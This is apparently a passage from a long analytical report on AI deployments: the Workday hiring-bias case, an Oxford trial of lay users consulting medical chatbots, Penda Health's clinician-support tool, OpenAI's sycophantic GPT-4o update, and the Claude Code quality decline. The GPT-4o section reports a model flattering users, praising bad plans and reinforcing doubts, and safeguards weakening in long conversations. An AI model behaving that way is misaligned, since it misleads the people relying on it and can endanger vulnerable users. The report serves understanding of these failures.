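In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. Workday calls the allegations false. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and that it tests its products rigorously. The disability claim is that qualifications can indicate protected traits, as college affiliations did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Their experiment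 did not test Workday's products, so it can't show whether the claim is true.

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data that would settle the question. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday also does not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because its contracts say that the customers own them (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs would have to get those records from the employers to calculate impact ratios from them.

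On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday says it only supplies software and did not itself reject any of the applicants. It also argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If that is right, results pooled across all customers could hide large differences between employers, as in the audit above, and applicants would find it harder to sue as a group.

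Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use their reliance on AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The hearing on Workday's request to break up the age discrimination collective action is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

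## Chatbots giving medical advice to the public

A medical chatbot has only the information the user decides to type. Someone with a bad headache has to work out which details matter, describe them, and then judge the reply. Medical exam questions, the usual test of a model's medical knowledge, skip these steps because the examiner has already selected the facts and listed the possible answers.

### The Oxford trial

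In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much those steps matter. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. The five options ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

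Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults each worked through one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, which could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

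| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| **Choosing the right level of care** | | | |
| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant, in the final answer | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

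The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a correct condition, which implies that the control group succeeded no more than about 48% of the time. The groups did not clearly differ in how well they chose the level of care. About 43% of all answers on level of care were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

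In the trial, chatbot users were worse than people who searched the web at identifying what might be wrong, but they chose the right care about as often. Rebecca Payne, the family doctor who led the medical side of the study, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous", but these results support a weaker claim. On their own, the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average, so even flawless conversations would have left many people with bad advice.

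### Where the information was lost

The first three rows of the table show that accuracy fell at two points. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they read the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time when they relied on a participant's messages. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their answer.

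Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the symptoms of gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

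The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One model told a user in Britain to call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

Small differences in how people described their symptoms could also change the advice completely. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would probably have asked about.

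The second loss came from the way the models presented their suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Participants had few ways to tell good suggestions from bad. One explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better but unusual method, holding back a symptom to check whether the model's suggestion fitted it.

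### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers then asked whether a developer could have predicted these results without recruiting participants. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but a model's score on a condition had almost no relation to how well its users did on the scenario involving that condition. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

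Simulated patients did much better than the real participants, although they had seemed a more promising test because they hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

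A test whose scores are too high can still be useful if it shows which cases are hard, but the test with simulated patients did this only weakly. If scenarios that were ten points easier for simulated patients had also been ten points easier for people, the line relating the two scores would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, which is no relationship. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios per model, but none of the margins comes near 1.

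The simulated patients were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they got the level of care right all ten times or wrong all ten times. One likely reason is that the same model played every patient. It was also good at picking out the important facts in a written scenario and at understanding another model's reply, both of which real participants found hard.

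*SIM-UT* (2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic. Its simulated patients write in several languages and regional dialects, misspell words, give one-word answers and change the subject, in more than 5,000 turns of conversation with ChatGPT, Claude and a medical model called MedGemma. This should expose more failures in how models handle incomplete messages. A developer can check whether the simulation also reproduces what people do with the advice afterwards only by comparing it with real users.

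### Would newer models do better?

The Oxford trial used old models, an obvious objection that heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* raised when the results appeared. Newer models do have more medical knowledge. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a Mass General Brigham study in which the most recent models outperformed older ones when tested alone.

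More knowledge would not have helped the old models much with naming conditions, because they already named them correctly 95% of the time when given all the facts. A newer model would have to ask about missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation instead of a list. Newer models may well do this, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

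OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot built for health questions, in January 2026. Researchers tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, according to the abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, including for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

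OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, which is designed for follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026). That is a fair criticism of a test without users, but the Oxford results show that a conversation can also make things worse, so OpenAI's reply needs evidence from real conversations. Advisory Board also quotes John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA Health, who said products like this should go through a controlled trial before release.

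A larger trial in China could provide some of that evidence. Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration*. The trial compares people's first guesses with their answers after using a chatbot or an ordinary search engine, according to Veeva's entry *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. Its results would show whether the Oxford finding holds in another country and with somewhat newer models.

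The trial has other limitations besides the age of its models. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to play patients. Real patients are more frightened, but they can also answer questions about their pain that the written scenarios don't cover. Most of the scenarios described common illnesses, and the control group could use the NHS website, so chatbots might compare better where reliable health information is harder to find.

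### A tool that helped clinicians in Nairobi

GPT-4o, one of the three models in the Oxford trial, did better in a different role at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often have no specialist to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and look for mistakes.

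The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only on request. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how the clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts, such as a full review of the case. Penda's staff checked 100 of its responses and found none unsafe. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice.

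In January 2025, Penda released a second version that runs automatically. Whenever the officer finishes a section of the record, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the officer may open or ignore. Red shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this version in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without). Doctors who did not know which visits had used AI then graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666. The reductions that Korom and colleagues report imply roughly these error rates:

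| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Penda would avoid one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The graders still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. They saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may come from better record-keeping. Two doctors who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees helped write it.

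### Getting clinicians to act on the warnings

The software alone had little effect at first. During the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same share as among clinicians who could not see the warnings. The 4% reduction in treatment errors that month was small enough to be due to chance.

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found several causes. The system had slowed down because so many people were using it at once, a problem that earlier testing had missed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the warning came too late to change the prescription. Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also appointed experienced users at each clinic to help colleagues, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared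 with everyone else's.

The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes that set off a warning. Penda had meanwhile relaxed the criteria for red warnings, because early versions required more detail about patients' histories than a busy clinic could record. Without that change, the tool might have caused the same alert fatigue as Epic's sepsis model.

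### The later randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with patient outcomes as the main measure. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the AI tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

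The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

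The trial did not show that patients benefited, but it could not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the treatment failure rate, which was optimistic. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people because treatment failures are so rare in primary care.

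Independent Kenyan doctors again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so its effect may have been weaker than in the earlier study.

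### Experts, lay users and interruptions

The Oxford and Nairobi studies measured different things, so their results do not show exactly how much a user's expertise matters. But it clearly helps at the first step. A clinical officer routinely records the patient's temperature, heart rate and history, so the model receives much of what the Oxford participants left out.

Expertise protects people less reliably when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors used a language model on skin cases without knowing that some of its answers were incorrect. Their accuracy improved overall, but they accepted some of the wrong answers. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, as some did when they ignored the warnings in Nairobi.

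A tool that interrupts can help with problems the user has not noticed. In the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She would have had no reason to press a button for advice about a cold.

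This design is hard to copy for the public, because a person at home does not fill in a medical record that software could check. One alternative is to teach people what to tell a chatbot. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, asks whether the NHS should do this, since patients already use chatbots where they once used Google. Such lessons might help people give more complete descriptions, but they would not make it much easier to tell which of two plausible diagnoses is right.

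Alternatively, the chatbot can lead the interview, as a doctor would. Google tested one that took medical histories from 98 patients at a hospital, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six. With 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and people who consult a chatbot at home have no doctor watching.

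## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT and one of the three in the Oxford trial, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model had praised poor ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger and doubts. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first statement on the update.

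A few days later, OpenAI published a postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the training and each check before release. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds accounts from more than 40 current and former employees.

### How the reward signals combined

For each update, OpenAI first trains the model on example answers written by people or by other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the response, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

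The postmortem gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum. If signal *i* gives a response the score *rᵢ* and has the weight *wᵢ*, the total reward is

R = Σᵢ *wᵢrᵢ*.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and two signals score a candid reply and a flattering one. The numbers are invented.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
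| User ratings | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total, with ratings at 20% of the weight | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Total, with ratings at 50% of the weight | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The primary signal scores the candid reply higher by the same margin at every weighting, but training rewards flattery once user ratings carry more than about 43% of the weight.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

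The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but such changes can still favor flattery in combination. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.12. The candid reply still leads by 0.18 after any one change and by 0.06 after any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06, and training begins to push the model toward flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish tests that separated the changes.

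Sycophancy has sources other than user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest single increase. A company that ignored thumbs-up ratings could therefore still produce a flattering model. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, which concerns the difference between two versions of one model.

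### What each check found

The *offline evaluations* covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

In its safety evaluations, OpenAI mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user. The evaluations also included questions about suicide and health, but a model could pass them all and still tell an honest user that a bad plan was brilliant. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

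Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. OpenAI and the Times give different accounts of how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

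In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried HH preferred its responses and were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI released the model with these good results, despite the testers' unfavourable impressions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the company for letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts, which he thought was its biggest mistake.

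### Why the A/B test could not detect flattery

OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and how much people use the product. All of these can rise because a model is more useful or because it is more flattering. Write ΔU for the change in a score due to usefulness and ΔF for the change due to flattery. The test measures only the sum,

ΔM = ΔU + ΔF.

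If a new version loses two points for being less useful and gains five for flattery, its score rises by three. Testing it with more users would measure the three-point rise more precisely but would not reveal the two-point loss.

The A/B test also wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to decide whether it had improved. A model trained this way should earn more thumbs-up ratings even if its answers are no better.

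To detect flattery, testers need a standard other than the user's approval. For example, they could submit the same essay once as the user's work and once as a stranger's, and check whether the feedback changes.

People don't always prefer more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made economic decisions, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one told to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). These were short conversations about set tasks, so people may feel differently when they talk about their own lives. Still, the result suggests that a company can't assume it knows whether flattery will raise or lower its ratings.

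### Four days from release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published the postmortem |

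Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The rollout took two days, so OpenAI had little time to learn from the first users before everyone had the new version. OpenAI could change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, much faster than it could replace the model.

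The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because restoring an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August.

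In the postmortem OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of behaviour, including personality, block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models early, and to publish known limitations with each update. (It later tried to forecast a new model's behaviour from past conversations, which a later section covers.)

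### Safeguards that weakened in long conversations

Four months after the rollback, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged a different weakness. ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. The model might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentioned suicidal thoughts, but give a harmful answer many messages later.

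Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards did not weaken, because a small chance of harm in each reply adds up over many replies, as described in the first section. With a 0.1% chance of harm per reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 500 would be about 39%. OpenAI's admission means the chance per reply can also rise.

Sycophancy also builds up over a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight current models over five messages. Of the sycophantic failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, compared with the 80% expected if they were spread evenly over the five replies. A test of first replies alone would have missed that 94%.

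### How many users showed signs of crisis

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave the company's first estimates of such distress among users. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then.

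| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The numbers are also sensitive to small detection errors, as OpenAI warned. If only 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users would report about 0.07%. Missed cases would make the estimate too low.

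The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. Many people have such symptoms without using a chatbot, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who did not use one. At the estimated rates, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is too few to affect an average much, so the test could reveal little about this group.

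Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT had found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. That could mean heavy use harms people, or that people who are already struggling use ChatGPT more.

In October, OpenAI also estimated that its latest GPT-5 update had cut undesirable responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in real use. On its automated test of such conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92% for the update. But OpenAI had built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes any later model look better by comparison. Clinicians recruited by the company found a smaller improvement, with the updated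 model giving 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o.

### Lawsuits and new laws

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, the day the company acknowledged the weakness in long conversations. Their son had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the HH update, so the case is about more than that release.

Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a minor. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a page on a Japanese incident tracker. OpenAI's postmortem confirms that testers had misgivings about the April 2025 update, but it does not address the claim about GPT-4o's original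 release in May 2024.

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. On 13 October California's governor signed SB 243, which since January 2026 has required operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states want changes to the product as well as penalties and damages. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, as Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states may therefore be able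 to win without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average gives little information about the heaviest users. OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic, that its tests missed this and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The courts have yet to decide on the allegations that OpenAI meant to make users dependent and that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

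### Whether newer models flatter less

OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. In October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in its tests on suicide and self-harm improved by 39% after it gave the model short safety summaries of earlier conversations.

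Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. HH had done well in its A/B test partly because people came back to it daily.

Independent measurements do not show sycophancy declining steadily across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial preference than against it, and they found no significant trend after 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

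*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran established sycophancy tests on four recent models and found rates at or near zero, which it attributes to the tests having become too easy. The samples were very small. Models may no longer make the obvious mistakes these tests measure, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objects, but may still flatter people in subtler ways. In a 2026 analysis that Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

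In the longer conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues simulated, failure rates ranged from 26% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27% of the time. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use because the researchers chose difficult scenarios. They did not test GPT-4o for comparison.

Telling Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophantic failures to 3%, but in a separate set of scenarios it ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings in 15% of conversations, up from 1%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophantic failures to 8% without making the model colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well with real users.

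## The decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful and careless. Claude Code uses a Claude model to read and edit a developer's files and run commands. On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the decline to three changes in the product. None of them altered the models, and software that called the same models directly through Anthropic's application programming interface (API) worked as before.

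### The layers around a model

A language model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and it keeps no memory between requests. The software around it determines the rest of what a user experiences, and the company can change that software at any time.

Claude Code is the model's "harness", the program that assembles each request. A request contains Anthropic's system prompt, followed by the conversation so far, including the files the model has read and the reasoning it wrote before earlier actions. Without this context, the model has no record of why it made earlier edits. The request also carries settings such as the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before acting. Serving software then sends the request to one of many computers. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving software uses these probabilities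 to pick one.

A test of a model covers one combination of these layers. If engineers then rewrite the prompt or drop part of the context, the model gets different inputs from those in the test, just as a vision model does when its camera mount loosens.

### Three changes in seven weeks

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default effort | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
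| 26 March to 10 April | Earlier reasoning discarded at every turn | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limit in the system prompt | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium after releasing Opus 4.6 there in February, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box and, after complaints, added reminders and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the high default on 7 April and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

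The tests had predicted the loss of quality in this case. Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind, perhaps because a small average loss can include a larger one on the hardest tasks. Not every user saw the dialog box. One developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they learned of the new default only when quality collapsed, and that they lost about a day's work.

**Discarded reasoning.** Anthropic caches a processed copy of each recent conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every message. It deletes the copy after a period of inactivity, which makes an old session slow and expensive to resume. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens. Engineers therefore decided to delete old reasoning from sessions idle for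 over an hour. The software was supposed to do this once, when the user returned.

Because of a bug, it did so at every later turn too. Suppose a developer came back from lunch and sent ten more messages. By the tenth, Claude should have had its reasoning from the previous nine, but it had only the latest block. If the developer sent a message while Claude was working on a task, Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. It kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

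The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. A cache is useful only while the beginning of the text stays the same, and each deletion changed the beginning, which caused extra processing. Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write a lot, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. (A tool call is an action such as opening a file.) Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

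Anthropic has not explained why shorter text led to worse code. A model may do some of its checking in the text it writes between actions, so a limit on words would also limit the checking. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ makes a similar argument. The user says that other instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt and that overriding them improved the results. But the user's workaround targeted five problems at once, so it doesn't show how much any one instruction mattered.

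### How the changes got past the checks

Many Anthropic employees who used Claude Code in their work had a version meant for testing new features instead of the public one. A separate internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tried the public version.

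The bug also passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test. It arose from an interaction between Claude Code, the API and the reasoning feature, and only in sessions left idle. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns one bug, the engineers already knew which repositories to supply, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. Opus 4.7 was also released three weeks after the bug was.

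The length limit passed the first set of evaluations because they were too narrow, and a drop of this size is hard to detect in any case. Suppose Claude solves 70% of 500 test tasks with the old prompt and 67% of another 500 with the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. Distinguishing a real three-point drop from chance would take nearly 4,000 tasks per version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

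### Complaints as a warning signal

Users noticed problems that the tests had missed. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Each fault affected different people at different times. A developer who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until 16 April, while a colleague using the same model might have been affected by two faults at once in late March.

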